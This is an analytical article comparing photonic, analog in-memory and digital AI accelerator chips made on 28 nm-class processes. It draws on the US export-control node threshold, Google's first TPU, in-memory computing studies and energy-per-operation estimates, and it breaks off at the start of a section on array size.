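# Photonic, analog and digital AI chips on 28 nm-class processes: which does better?

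## What is being compared, and what does a 28 nm limit rule out?

An AI accelerator is a chip that specialises in the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. Most accelerators on the market are digital, meaning they represent numbers as ones and zeros and multiply them with logic gates. Researchers and a few companies have also built analog in-memory chips, which add electric currents or charges inside a memory array, and photonic chips, which carry numbers on light and multiply them by changing its brightness or phase. Both kinds give slightly inexact answers, but their makers hope they will use much less energy than digital chips.

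Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Photonic and analog chips can be made on older production lines, so some people claim that an actor without advanced factories could use them to catch up. According to *Controlling Light*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Yichen Shen, chief executive of the photonic computing company Lightelligence, made this claim as early as 2020. He argued that photonics depends little on the manufacturing process, so 28 nm electronics could match the effect of 7 nm electronics. *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips*, from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, adds that photonic chips use larger features and that China has plenty of the older machinery. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils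 world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) reported a similar claim by the developer Anatrix that mature production lines can manufacture its analog AX100.

Some of the doubts come from inside the field. *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* (Jiang, 2026) quoted Zou Weiwen, director of a new photonic computing laboratory in Shanghai, on the technology's advantages in bandwidth, latency and energy efficiency. But in The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab as it bets on light* (2026), Zou conceded "fundamental scientific challenges" and a lack of mature software. The CSIS commentary is open to Shen's idea but warns that photonic processors do only a narrow range of tasks and that practical optical computing may be years or decades away.

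Neither photonic chips nor digital chips on a 28 nm process need extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features and whose machines China cannot buy. Avoiding it is therefore not an advantage for photonics in this comparison, though advocates often cite it as one. A photonic or analog chip from an older line should be compared with a digital chip from the same line.

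### What the node name means

Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, with a length, such as 28 nm, 16 nm or 7 nm. The length no longer matches any particular dimension. WikiChip's encyclopedia entry *16 nm* calls that label "simply a commercial name", and the transistor gates on Intel's "14 nm" process repeat every 70 nm. IRDS's *More Moore* (2016), part of an industry roadmap, noted that manufacturers had not agreed on names. It listed the dimensions that determine how tightly logic packs, including the spacing of gates and metal wires.

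The clearest difference between 28 nm and 16 nm processes is the shape of the transistor. A 28 nm transistor is planar, meaning that its gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off, lies on top of a flat channel. As the channel gets shorter, the gate controls it less well, and current leaks through when the transistor should be off. A 16 nm transistor is a FinFET, or fin field-effect transistor, whose channel stands up as a thin fin with the gate covering it on three sides. It switches off more completely and can run at a lower voltage, which saves a good deal of energy because switching energy rises with the square of the voltage.

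Wu, Lin and colleagues (2013), engineers at the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC, compared the company's first 16 nm FinFET process with its planar 28 nm process. The 16 nm process had twice the logic density and could either run more than 35% faster or use more than 55% less power. Finer planar processes provide only part of this gain. TSMC (2014) reported that an improved 16 nm process used half the power of its planar 20 nm process at the same speed. The next big step brought about as large a gain, with TSMC reporting that its 7 nm process used roughly 65% less power than 16 nm and had more than three times the logic density.

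Multiplying the two steps gives a rough estimate of the gap that must be closed for Shen's claim to hold. Digital logic at 7 nm needs about 0.45 × 0.35, or 16%, of the power it needs at 28 nm for the same work, and it fits more than six times as many gates into the same area. These are a manufacturer's figures for logic, and whole chips gain less, partly because wires benefit less from shrinking than transistors do. IRDS projected a 22% speed gain per node for circuits without long wiring, but only 9% for circuits full of tightly spaced metal.

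### Where the export controls draw their line

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, defines the threshold in *Part 772*. In the text in force on 11 August 2026, a logic chip is "advanced-node" if it has a non-planar transistor architecture or comes from a production node of 16/14 nm or less. The definition refers to a figure in the 2016 roadmap for the meaning of "16/14 nm", though the same roadmap reported no consensus on node names.

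In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) explain the choice by transistor type. A manufacturer that cannot make FinFETs cannot keep packing more transistors onto a chip, so a limit there caps the computing power it can produce. They mistakenly call 16/14 nm the last planar node. TSMC's 16 nm and Intel's 14 nm processes both use FinFETs, and Rhodium Group's *Appendix Freeze in Place* (2022) puts the last planar node at 22 nm. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, because meeting either condition in the definition is enough.

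There are also more practical reasons. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) says the controls aim to slow China's military modernisation while interfering with commercial trade no more than necessary, and a line at 28 nm would have caught many ordinary chips for cars and appliances. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds that a factory can verify a chip's node immediately, whereas a customer may misstate its performance. Factories must now presume that a logic chip at 16/14 nm or below is a controlled AI chip, unless one of several exemptions applies.

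A 28 nm production line therefore falls outside the advanced-node definition, but the controls on finished AI chips are based on performance, so a fast enough chip could fall under them whatever its node. Rasser and Wolf also note that the United States and its allies had long barred exports to China of the technology for producing optical computers.

China can already make chips on processes finer than 28 nm. SMIC, its largest contract manufacturer, has made 7 nm-class chips for Huawei since at least 2023, using older lithography machines. The 28 nm limit is a scenario that fits the many states and firms with nothing better than a mature-process factory. It would fit China only if its finer production failed or was fully committed to other uses.

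### One multiplication, four ways

A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, the activations, and multiplies it by a grid of weights, the fixed numbers that training has produced. Each output is the sum of one row of weights times the inputs, or *yᵢ* = Σⱼ *wᵢⱼxⱼ*. With a 3 by 3 grid and the inputs 1, 2 and 3:

| Row of weights | Products and sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 2×1 + 1×2 + 3×3 | 13 |
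| 1, 4, 2 | 1×1 + 4×2 + 2×3 | 15 |
| 5, 1, 1 | 5×1 + 1×2 + 1×3 | 10 |

That takes nine multiply-accumulates (MACs), each a multiplication and an addition, so eighteen operations. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 takes 16.8 million MACs. CSIS puts matrix multiplication at over 90% of the operations in running a trained network, so a chip that does little else can still be worth building. Each weight here is used in one MAC. If the chip sends a second list of inputs through before replacing the weights, each weight is used in two. This *weight reuse* matters a great deal once the energy of fetching weights from memory is counted.

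**Digital accelerators** often use a systolic array, a grid of small multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours. *Design and Optimization of Efficient Digital Machine Learning Accelerators* (Tang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3 by 3 array whose first column holds the weights 2, 1 and 3, from top to bottom. In the first clock cycle, the top multiplier in that column multiplies the input 1 by the weight 2 and passes the product, 2, down. In the second, the middle one multiplies the input 2 by the weight 1 and adds the product, which brings the running sum to 4. In the third, the bottom one multiplies the input 3 by the weight 3, adds the product and outputs 13. The inputs also move right into the other columns, which output 15 and 10 one and two cycles later. A new list of inputs can start every cycle, so a full array finishes one list per cycle. The result is exact, and designers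 can move the same design to another process relatively easily.

**Digital in-memory computing** keeps the arithmetic exact but puts the logic inside the memory that holds the weights, which saves energy because the weights hardly move. A common method feeds in the inputs one bit at a time. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, or 01, 10 and 11 in binary, and the weights are 2, 1 and 3. The inputs' last bits are 1, 0 and 1, which select the weights 2 and 3, and a tree of adders gives 5. Their first bits are 0, 1 and 1, which select 1 and 3 and give 4. The first bits count double, so the total is 5 + 2×4 = 13. Tang and colleagues say that recent in-memory work has shifted towards digital designs because they tolerate variations in manufacturing, voltage and temperature better than analog circuits do.

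**Analog in-memory computing** uses circuit laws to compute the sum. In one version, each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance and each input arrives as a voltage. The current through a cell is the product of the two, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. Conductances of 2, 1 and 3 units under voltages of 1, 2 and 3 units produce a total current of 13 units in one step. Other versions add charges on capacitors. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) then reads the total, and noise may turn 13 into 12.6 or 13.5. The ADC also takes energy and area, often a large share of the total.

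The AX100 does a different job, which Global Times describes as solving matrix equations. Given the weights and the outputs 13, 15 and 10, it would find the inputs 1, 2 and 3. This is useful in some training methods and in radio signal processing, but the chip's speed at it doesn't show how fast it would multiply matrices.

**Photonic accelerators** put each input on a beam of light. In a simple design, the beams have brightness 1, 2 and 3, and each passes through an element that transmits a share of the light proportional to a weight. The element can only dim a beam, so the weights 2, 1 and 3 are divided by 3 to give ⅔, ⅓ and 1. A detector collects all three beams and registers 4⅓, which the electronics multiply by 3 to get 13. Other designs split and recombine beams so that they interfere. Light of several colours can pass through the same element at once, each colour carrying its own inputs,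 and this is the main source of the high speeds that designers project. Negative weights need extra hardware, such as a second detector whose reading the chip subtracts.

### A photonic product is two chips

A photonic die needs an electronic companion chip because light does not store the weights or run the rest of the network. The companion chip contains memory, control logic, digital-to-analog converters (DACs) to set the beams, and ADCs to read the detectors. Lightelligence packaged the two chips together in its 2021 system, PACE.

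The features on the photonic die are large because the wavelength of the light is long, usually above 1,000 nm, so a finer process helps little and an old factory suits this half of the product. *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (Liu, 2026) reports a proposal to stamp the patterns without the deep-ultraviolet machines that mature factories use, though others dispute its value, citing volumes and yields. The companion chip is ordinary electronics, so it has the same energy and area penalties at 28 nm as a digital accelerator.

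Advocates' examples often leave out the process used for the supporting electronics. CSIS cites a claim by Lightmatter, an American competitor of Lightelligence, that its photonics on a 90 nm process beat a 7 nm Nvidia processor on certain tasks. The supporting electronics were reportedly made on a 12 nm process, which is more advanced than the export-control threshold allows, and a designer with only a 28 nm factory could not have made them. Packaging can raise a similar problem. The US legal definition of a mature chip, in eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, covers planar logic of the 28 nm generation or older but excludes any product that joins its dies by advanced three-dimensional stacking.

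### Measures and boundaries

Designers quote speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. Dividing by power gives TOPS/W, the usual measure of energy efficiency, and dividing by chip area gives TOPS/mm², the measure of density. One TOPS/W corresponds to one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation, so 10 TOPS/W means 0.1 picojoules per operation, or 0.2 per MAC, which counts as two operations.

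TOPS is normally a peak figure that assumes every multiplier is in use. Real networks rarely fit the array well enough to use them all. Tang and colleagues report a digital prototype that used 87% of its multipliers on one image-recognition network, VGG-16, and 61% on another, AlexNet.

The size of an "operation" also varies. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 one-bit products, so by a common rough conversion, 100 TOPS/W at one bit is equivalent to about 1.6 TOPS/W at eight bits. For analog and photonic chips, the relevant precision is the number of *effective bits*, the bits of the result that remain usable after noise and distortion. This number can be lower than the number of bits the converter outputs.

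The largest differences come from what the designers count:

| Boundary | What it includes | Further items for a photonic chip |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | One computing array and its immediate circuits | Modulators, detectors, converters |
| Chip | All arrays, on-chip memory, control, data movement | Laser, temperature control, the whole companion chip |
| Whole system | External memory and the link to it, while a complete model runs | The same |

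An array that does 10 TOPS on 0.1 W has a macro efficiency of 100 TOPS/W. If the rest of the chip draws 0.4 W, the chip figure is 20 TOPS/W, and if external memory draws another 0.5 W, the system figure is 10 TOPS/W. All three figures are correct, but comparing one design's macro figure with another's system figure can show a tenfold advantage even when the two designs are equally efficient.

Natalino, Li and colleagues (2024) compared analog and photonic devices with graphics processors in *Performance Tradeoffs of General-Purpose Digital Hardware and Application-Specific Analog Hardware*. They found that some of these devices were 100 to 1,000 times more efficient, but they acknowledge that many of the analog figures come from small or partial demonstrations, and some from projections. Their baseline is also a general-purpose processor, which spends energy on flexibility that a dedicated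 digital accelerator leaves out, and they don't correct for differences in process node or precision. The paper is a fair survey of reported results, but it can't show which technology a designer with a 28 nm factory should choose.

A fair comparison requires electronics on the same node, equal precision and the same system boundary, with measured results kept separate from projected ones. Shen's claim can then be tested. An analog or photonic product with 28 nm electronics beats digital if it does the same work at the same precision using less energy than a 28 nm digital accelerator. To match 7 nm digital logic, it would have to use about a sixth of that accelerator's energy, based on TSMC's figures.

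## How good can a digital accelerator on 28 nm be?

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the best-documented digital accelerator on a 28 nm process. Google began using it in its data centres in 2015 for inference, running networks already trained on other machines. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip and reports how fast it ran the company's production networks. The engineers designed, built and deployed it in 15 months and had no time to add many energy-saving features, so a 28 nm digital chip can probably do better than the TPU.

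### Google's first TPU

The TPU's core is a systolic array of 256 by 256 multipliers, each of which does one 8-bit MAC per clock cycle. At 700 million cycles a second and two operations per MAC, the 65,536 multipliers have a peak speed of about 92 TOPS. The chip draws 40 W when busy, but Google has to provide electricity and cooling for its rated power of 75 W. Google did not publish the exact die size, but it is at most half that of a 662 mm² Intel processor, or 331 mm².

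The TPU's peak efficiency is therefore 2.3 TOPS/W at its busy power, or 1.2 TOPS/W at its rated power, and its density is at least 0.28 TOPS/mm². An efficiency of 2.3 TOPS/W corresponds to 0.87 picojoules per MAC, including on-chip memory and control but not the host server. Adding the host server's share raises the power to 118 W per TPU and lowers the efficiency to 0.8 TOPS/W.

An ordinary processor uses most of its energy on control and fetching numbers, and very little on arithmetic. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, reports that an 8-bit addition takes only 0.03 picojoules on a 45 nm process. In the TPU's systolic array, more than 100 multipliers use each number after a single fetch, which cuts the overhead energy per operation more than tenfold. *Hybrid Systolic Array Accelerator with Optimized Dataflow* (2025) found a smaller saving from reuse in simulations of a language-model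 accelerator laid out on 28 nm. A vector unit, which can't reuse weights this way, needed 36% more energy than the systolic designs to process a long prompt.

Even so, the array takes up only about a quarter of the TPU's die. A 24 MiB memory for activations takes up almost a third, and control logic just 2%.

Jouppi and colleagues ran six networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work on the TPU, which averaged 21.4 TOPS, or 23% of its peak. That average counts each network equally, although convolutional networks, which suit the chip best, made up only 5% of the work. Weighting the networks by use gives about 11 TOPS. The chip still drew 88% of its full power at a tenth of full load, so 21.4 TOPS means roughly 0.5 TOPS/W.

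The main cause was the external memory, which supplied 34 billion one-byte weights a second to an array that could do 46 trillion MACs a second. To keep the array busy, each weight had to be used in about 1,350 MACs every time it was loaded. MLP0, a common network, processed requests in batches of 200, so it used each weight only 200 times per load. Counting each MAC as two operations, the memory limited MLP0 to 34 billion × 200 × 2 operations a second, or 13.6 TOPS, and it reached 12.3. A larger batch would have raised this limit, but the application's developers allowed only 7 milliseconds per answer because users were waiting.

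| Network | MACs per weight loaded | Ceiling (TOPS) | Measured (TOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0, fully connected | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| LSTM0, recurrent | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| CNN0, convolutional | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 |
| CNN1, convolutional | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 |

CNN1 is slow for different reasons. Some of its layers are too shallow to fill the array, so about half the multipliers did no useful work even when the array was running. Four other layers used each weight only 32 times and spent much of their time waiting for memory.

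Google's engineers also modelled a TPU on the same process with the faster memory used in graphics cards of the time. They estimated that this change would triple the average speed and add 10 W per chip, which works out at about 1.3 TOPS/W on real work. Much of the TPU's shortfall therefore came from its memory system, and loading weights from the same memory would have slowed an analog or photonic array too.

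### A graphics processor on the same process

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with Nvidia's K80, a graphics card with two dies, also made on a 28 nm process. Each K80 die measures 561 mm² and draws 98 W when busy. As Google ran it, each die had a peak of 2.8 trillion 32-bit floating-point operations a second, or 0.03 trillion per watt and 0.005 trillion per square millimetre. The TPU's peak is 80 times higher per watt and at least 55 times higher per square millimetre.

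Part of that gap comes from precision. An 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one, and the K80 used 32 bits. Google's networks were accurate enough for its purposes at 8 bits, so it could make that saving. When both chips ran those networks within the required response times, a TPU die was 13 to 15 times as fast as a K80 die and did 25 to 29 times as much work per watt, not counting the host servers' power.

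An analog or photonic chip that beats a 28 nm graphics processor tenfold is therefore still behind a digital accelerator from 2015. Nvidia has since added matrix units to its graphics processors, so the gap between graphics processors and digital accelerators is now much smaller.

### Digital in-memory computing

Research chips made on the same process as the TPU have far higher reported efficiencies because their multiplying gates and adder trees are inside the memory. Several rows of memory cells often share one gate to save space.

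Tu, Wang and colleagues (2022) presented a 28 nm digital in-memory processor that does 36.5 trillion operations a second per watt (TOPS/W) with 8-bit integers and 29.2 with BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format common in training. Peking University's *Compute-In-Memory Chip Goes Digital* (2022) reports 27.38 TOPS/W at 8 bits for a macro by Huang Ru, Yan Bonan and their group. These figures are 12 to 16 times the TPU's 2.3 TOPS/W, but they are peak figures for computing arrays, and several factors inflate them.

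One is voltage. Designers usually quote efficiency at the lowest voltage at which the circuit works, where it is also slowest. *Balancing FP8 Computation Accuracy and Efficiency on Digital CIM* (2026) presents a 28 nm macro that runs at 0.6 to 0.9 volts and 50 to 250 MHz. In simulations of the finished layout, it reaches 27.3 TOPS/W at the lowest voltage. Its peak density of 0.92 TOPS/mm² requires the highest clock speed, and at 50 MHz the density would be only 0.18. The TPU's array, excluding the rest of the die, achieves at least 1.1 TOPS/mm². Digital in-memory computing saves energy, but it doesn't necessarily fit more arithmetic into the same area. A 16-kilobit macro that Wang and colleagues designed at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University is a more extreme case, with a simulated 43 TOPS/W but only 0.15 TOPS/mm².

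Zeros also lower the energy per operation, because a gate that doesn't switch uses very little energy. *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst, 2024) notes that Tu and colleagues quote their results for weights that are half zeros and inputs that change half the time. A dense network would need more energy per operation.

Macro figures also leave out the rest of the chip. The Peking University macro stores 32 kilobits, or 4,096 8-bit weights. At its storage density, a language model with 6.7 billion weights would fill about 64 dies of 800 mm² each, so a practical chip has to keep replacing the weights in its arrays. Sun and colleagues modelled a macro together with a 256 KB cache and the traffic to memory. For a 32 by 32 array, including the cache and traffic at least halved the energy efficiency and cut the density more than tenfold. Larger arrays lose less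 only if the network's layers are big enough to fill them.

Halving the two measured figures leaves 14 to 18 TOPS/W, and running a dense network at a useful clock speed would lower them further. Even so, a complete chip of this kind should use several times less energy per operation than the TPU. It is therefore harder for analog macros to beat than the TPU is, and their figures need the same deductions. Digital in-memory chips are starting to reach the market, and Tang and colleagues name d-Matrix and Axelera AI among the companies developing them.

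### What the old node costs

A gate's switching energy is its capacitance times the square of its voltage. Sun and colleagues give 0.7 femtofarads for a simple gate at 28 nm, so at 0.9 volts it uses about 0.57 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). They count a one-bit adder as six such gates, or 3.4 femtojoules.

These constants are enough to estimate the energy of a MAC. A digital in-memory array that sums 64 products with 8-bit weights needs 561 one-bit adders in its adder tree, according to the formula that Sun and colleagues use. The array takes in its inputs one bit at a time, so 8-bit inputs need eight passes. If every adder switches on every pass, that makes 4,488 one-bit additions and 15.3 picojoules for 64 MACs, or 0.24 picojoules each. The adders alone would therefore limit the array to about 8 TOPS/W. Reaching 27 or 36 TOPS/W on this process takes a lower voltage,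 many zeros in the data or a more efficient circuit design. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) cites 0.39 picojoules per MAC, or 5.1 TOPS/W, for a conventional 28 nm circuit that does 8-bit MACs.

A finer process saves energy by reducing capacitance and voltage, but estimates of the saving differ a lot. TSMC's figures imply that logic at 28 nm needs about six times the power and more than six times the area that it needs at 7 nm. *SegFold* (2026) uses similar rules of thumb, 5.5 times the power and 8 times the area. According to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, Google's chip designers found a much smaller average energy saving per operation, 2.6-fold, over the longer jump from 45 nm to 7 nm. *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021), a set of reading notes on Google's paper, lists gains of 2.1 to 3.2 times for multipliers and 2.4 to 4.3 times for adders. On-chip memory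 improved by only 1.3 to 2.4 times and wires by less than 2 times.

A working accelerator also spends energy moving data through wires and memory, so a whole chip on 28 nm probably uses well under six times the energy of one on 7 nm. The area penalty is harder to avoid, because each multiplier requires a certain number of gates.

Digital macros show the same pattern. *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (Houshmand, Sun and Verhelst, 2023) found that the efficiency and density of digital in-memory designs depend strongly on the node, while the node only marginally affects the energy efficiency of analog ones. *DCIM compiler*, from the IEEE Solid-State Circuits Society, gives 125 TOPS/W and 90 TOPS/mm² at 8 bits for a digital macro on a 3 nm process. That macro does three to five times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the measured 28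 nm designs. Its density is about ten times that of the densest 28 nm macro compared in *Balancing FP8 Computation Accuracy and Efficiency on Digital CIM*, and about a hundred times that of the macro presented there.

### What fits on 800 mm²

Leading AI chips use dies of around 800 mm², close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one piece. The table compares the TPU with two Nvidia chips, using areas, powers and peak speeds from *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*. The efficiencies use rated power for all three, and the last column scales each chip to the same area.

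| Chip | Process | Peak 8-bit TOPS | Rated power | TOPS/W | TOPS/mm² | TOPS on 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | 28 nm | 92 | 75 W | 1.2 | 0.28 | 222 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 624 | 250 W | 2.5 | 0.74 | 594 |
| H100 | 5 nm | 1,513 | 350 W | 4.3 | 1.80 | 1,441 |

Matching 800 mm² of H100 would take six or seven dies of the same size at the TPU's density, and 3.5 times the rated power. The gap in density is larger than the gap in energy, as expected from the figures for logic. The A100 is only about twice as efficient as the TPU, although its process technology is two big steps ahead. It also uses area and energy for features the TPU lacks, including 16-bit floating-point arithmetic and much faster memory.

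The H100 dates from 2022 and is no longer the leading chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists several newer ones, including Amazon's Trainium3, which uses a 3 nm process and began shipping in December 2025. According to the scaling table in *Defying Moore*, a 3 nm process fits about 1.6 times as much logic into a given area as a 5 nm process does. An H100-like design at 3 nm would therefore do roughly 2,300 TOPS on 800 mm², about ten times as much as the TPU's design.

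A modern 28 nm design could reduce that ratio. If the array took up half the die instead of a quarter, an 800 mm² chip with the TPU's density and energy per MAC would reach about 440 TOPS at a little over 190 W. This is a projection, and the chip would need much faster memory than the TPU had. Its peak speed would still be less than a third of the H100's.

### Can specialisation make up for the node?

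*Defying Moore* argues that better design can largely replace finer manufacturing. Both of its claims start from a 12 nm process, a refinement of 16 nm FinFET.

The first is that moving from 12 nm to 3 nm speeds up typical AI work by at most 2.9 times. The argument divides a program's running time into a part that depends on arithmetic, a part that depends on memory bandwidth and a part that depends on delays. A 3 nm chip of the same size does arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, because it has 6.7 times as many multipliers and a clock 2.2 times as fast. It gets no faster memory, since designers can attach the same memory to either chip. The study tries several values for delays, and a middle one is 2.6. Suppose that arithmetic takes 64% of the time on the 12 nm chip, memory 26% and delays 10%:

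speed-up = 1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

The reasoning is sound, but the result depends heavily on the 64%. The formula should use the share of time that arithmetic takes on the *older* chip, but the study takes its figure for BERT, a language model, from a hypothetical 3 nm chip, on which arithmetic is faster and so takes a smaller share. The study also reports measurements on Nvidia's V100, an actual 12 nm chip, where arithmetic took 72% of the time for BERT and 80% for a speech-recognition network. With those shares, the formula gives speed-ups of 3.2 and 4.5, so 2.9 isn't a maximum.

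At 28 nm the conclusion is weaker still. TSMC's comparison of 28 nm and 16 nm, combined with the study's own table, implies that a 12 nm chip is 2.3 times as dense as a 28 nm one and 1.7 times as fast, so it can do 3.9 times as much arithmetic in the same area. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds at 12 nm, divided as in the formula. At 28 nm the arithmetic takes 250 seconds instead of 64, memory still takes 26 and delays take about 15, for a total of 291 seconds. At 3 nm the whole job takes 34 seconds. The 3 nm chip is therefore about 8.5 times as fast as the 28 nm chip, compared with 2.9 times as fast as the 12 nm one, because the 28 nm chip spends most of its time on arithmetic. The gap stays small only for work that depends almost entirely on memory, such as writing text for one user at a time.

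The second claim is that a specialised 12 nm design can outperform Nvidia's chips. The design, Galileo, has many small cores that send data directly to one another and so fetch less from memory. A 498 mm² version with about the same peak speed as the A100 ran inference 2.5 times as fast as the A100, with 7 times the power efficiency. An 830 mm² version was 1.4 times as fast as the H100 and 3.8 times as efficient, though it was slower at training BERT, where the H100 uses 8-bit floating-point numbers.

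Galileo's results come from simulations, whereas the Nvidia results come from real chips with all their inefficiencies. Software for a new design is also a significant hurdle, according to the study. But the direction of the result is plausible, since the TPU also beat a graphics processor by a wide margin on the same node. In a smaller example, from *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI agent redesigned an open-source 8-bit systolic array for a simulated 7 nm process. The redesign cut the energy from 0.58 to 0.13 picojoules per MAC and more than halved the area, at the same clock speed. The original was evidently far from optimal, but the 4.5-fold energy saving is comparable to what logic gains from two major process generations.

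Galileo's figures can be scaled to 28 nm in the same rough way. The version that competes with the A100 would need about 1,150 mm², which is too large for one die. Cut down to 830 mm² and slowed to a 28 nm clock, it would have about 42% of its original arithmetic speed and would roughly match the A100. The larger version would be about a third as fast as the H100. The same work would take about 2.9 times as much power, so the efficiency advantage would fall from 7 times to 2.4 times against the A100 and from 3.8 times to 1.3 times against the H100. If the simulations are right, a very good 28 nm digital chip could rival a 7 nm graphics processor that Nvidia launched in 2020. It would take several 28 nm dies to rival each die of a newer chip.

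### What fewer bits save

Using numbers with fewer bits also saves energy and area. In the adder tree above, switching from 8-bit to 4-bit weights cuts the number of one-bit adders from 561 to 309, and 4-bit inputs take four passes instead of eight. The 64 MACs then need 1,236 one-bit additions rather than 4,488, so the energy per MAC falls by a factor of 3.6, from 0.24 to 0.07 picojoules. The tree is 45% smaller and finishes in half the time, so its density also rises by a factor of 3.6.

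More complete designs show similar or somewhat smaller gains from lower precision. *Balancing FP8 Computation Accuracy and Efficiency on Digital CIM* includes in its comparison an in-memory design built on a 40 nm process. Scaled to 28 nm, that design achieves 35.7 TOPS/W at 4 bits, 3.1 times its 11.4 TOPS/W at 8 bits. *Mitigating the Bandwidth Wall via Data-Streaming System-Accelerator Co-Design* (2026) estimated that going from 16-bit to 8-bit integers cuts the area of an ordinary systolic array by 53% and its power by 43%. The savings are less than fourfold because running sums must stay wide whatever the size of the inputs, and clocks and registers also need power.

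Weights can be compressed to fewer bits than activations. Patel and Singh report that one widely used method compresses the weights of language models to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy, while activations are harder to compress because a few are around a hundred times larger than the rest. Compressing only the weights still saves energy if the hardware processes them bit by bit. *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) modelled such a chip at 7 nm, running AI that controls robots. Replacing 8-bit weights with a mixture of 2-, 3- and 4-bit weights reduced the chip's energy per inference from 91 to 35 millijoules.

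None of these formats needs an advanced process. *MFSA* (2026) describes a systolic array laid out on TSMC's 28 nm process for a 1 GHz clock, with power simulated using data from the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The array supports several number formats, including microscaling formats, in which a block of small numbers shares one scale factor. Chips made at 3 nm can use the same formats, so using fewer bits does little to close the gap between nodes. It does make a 28 nm digital chip harder for analog and photonic designs to beat, especially if they can compete only at low precision.

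## Does analog in-memory computing beat digital on the same 28 nm process?

A digital in-memory array uses most of its energy in the adder trees that sum its products. An analog array replaces each tree with a shared wire, but the converter that reads the sum uses much more energy than the analog addition. Analog in-memory computing therefore saves energy only if each conversion covers many multiply-accumulate operations (MACs).

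### One multiplication in an analog array

Many analog designs for standard processes store their weights in SRAM, the memory used on almost every chip, and multiply with capacitors. In the earlier example, the weights are 2, 1 and 3, and the inputs are 1, 2 and 3. In binary, the weights are 10, 01 and 11. One column of memory cells stores the high bits, 1, 0 and 1, and another stores the low bits, 0, 1 and 1.

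A DAC on each row turns the row's input into a voltage, say 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 volts for three rows. Each cell charges a capacitor to its row's voltage if it stores a 1, and leaves it at 0 volts if it stores a 0. The capacitors in the high-bit column end up at 0.1, 0 and 0.3 volts, and those in the low-bit column at 0, 0.2 and 0.3 volts.

The array then connects all the capacitors in a column to one wire. The capacitors are equal in size, so the charge spreads until each has the average voltage, which is 0.133 volts in the high-bit column and 0.167 volts in the low-bit column. An ADC measures both. Multiplying each voltage by the number of rows, 3, and dividing by 0.1 volts gives sums of 4 and 5. The high bits count double, so digital logic computes 2×4 + 5 = 13.

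Because the wire carries an average, long columns are hard to read. Raising one input by one unit moves the column's voltage by 33 millivolts in the three-row example, but by only 0.1 millivolts in a column of 1,000 rows. Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe this effect as signal shrinkage in *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization*. An ADC for a longer column has to distinguish finer steps, which takes more energy.

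Other analog arrays add currents instead of charges, which has worked less well. Verhelst, Benini and Verma (2025) explain in *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* that the current through a memory cell varies between cells and is not exactly proportional to the input, and that these errors accumulate when many rows contribute at once. Metal capacitors match one another closely and hardly change with temperature, and chips that use them have summed more than 4,000 rows in one step.

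### Why the converters cost so much

Most in-memory designs use a successive-approximation ADC. It compares the voltage with a reference level, discards half the range and repeats on the other half. Each comparison yields one bit, so at low precision the energy grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits. At high precision, thermal noise becomes the limit. Halving the noise voltage takes four times the capacitance, so each further bit takes four times the energy.

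Rojkov and colleagues estimate that analog loses its energy advantage over digital at about 10 bits. The energy of a digital multiplier grows only with the square of the number of bits. They conclude that analog arrays are worthwhile mainly at 8 bits or fewer.

Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025), in *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing*, found that analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) take up to 60% of the energy in leading analog chips. In ISAAC, an influential design that uses resistive memory, converters and other circuits around the arrays take about half of the energy and a third of the area, according to an analysis cited in *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026). The ADCs' share of area varies a good deal between designs, at 15%, 22% and 57% of the macro in three designs compared in *CADC* (2025).

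Larger arrays do more MACs per conversion. An array with *N* inputs and *N* outputs does *N*² MACs but needs only *N* input conversions and *N* output conversions, which works out to *N*/2 MACs per conversion. An array with 64 inputs and outputs therefore does 32 MACs per conversion, and one with 1,024 does 512.

Bowen, Regev and colleagues (2023) use this argument in *Analog, In-memory Compute Architectures for Artificial Intelligence* to show that the energy per operation falls as 1/*N*. Several of them work for two companies, Neurophos and AlephZero, but the argument is simple enough to check by hand. It holds only if the weights stay in place while many inputs pass through. *N* is the size of the array or of the network's layer, whichever is smaller, so a 1,024-input array gains nothing from its extra rows on a layer with 64 inputs.

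### The energy of small and large arrays

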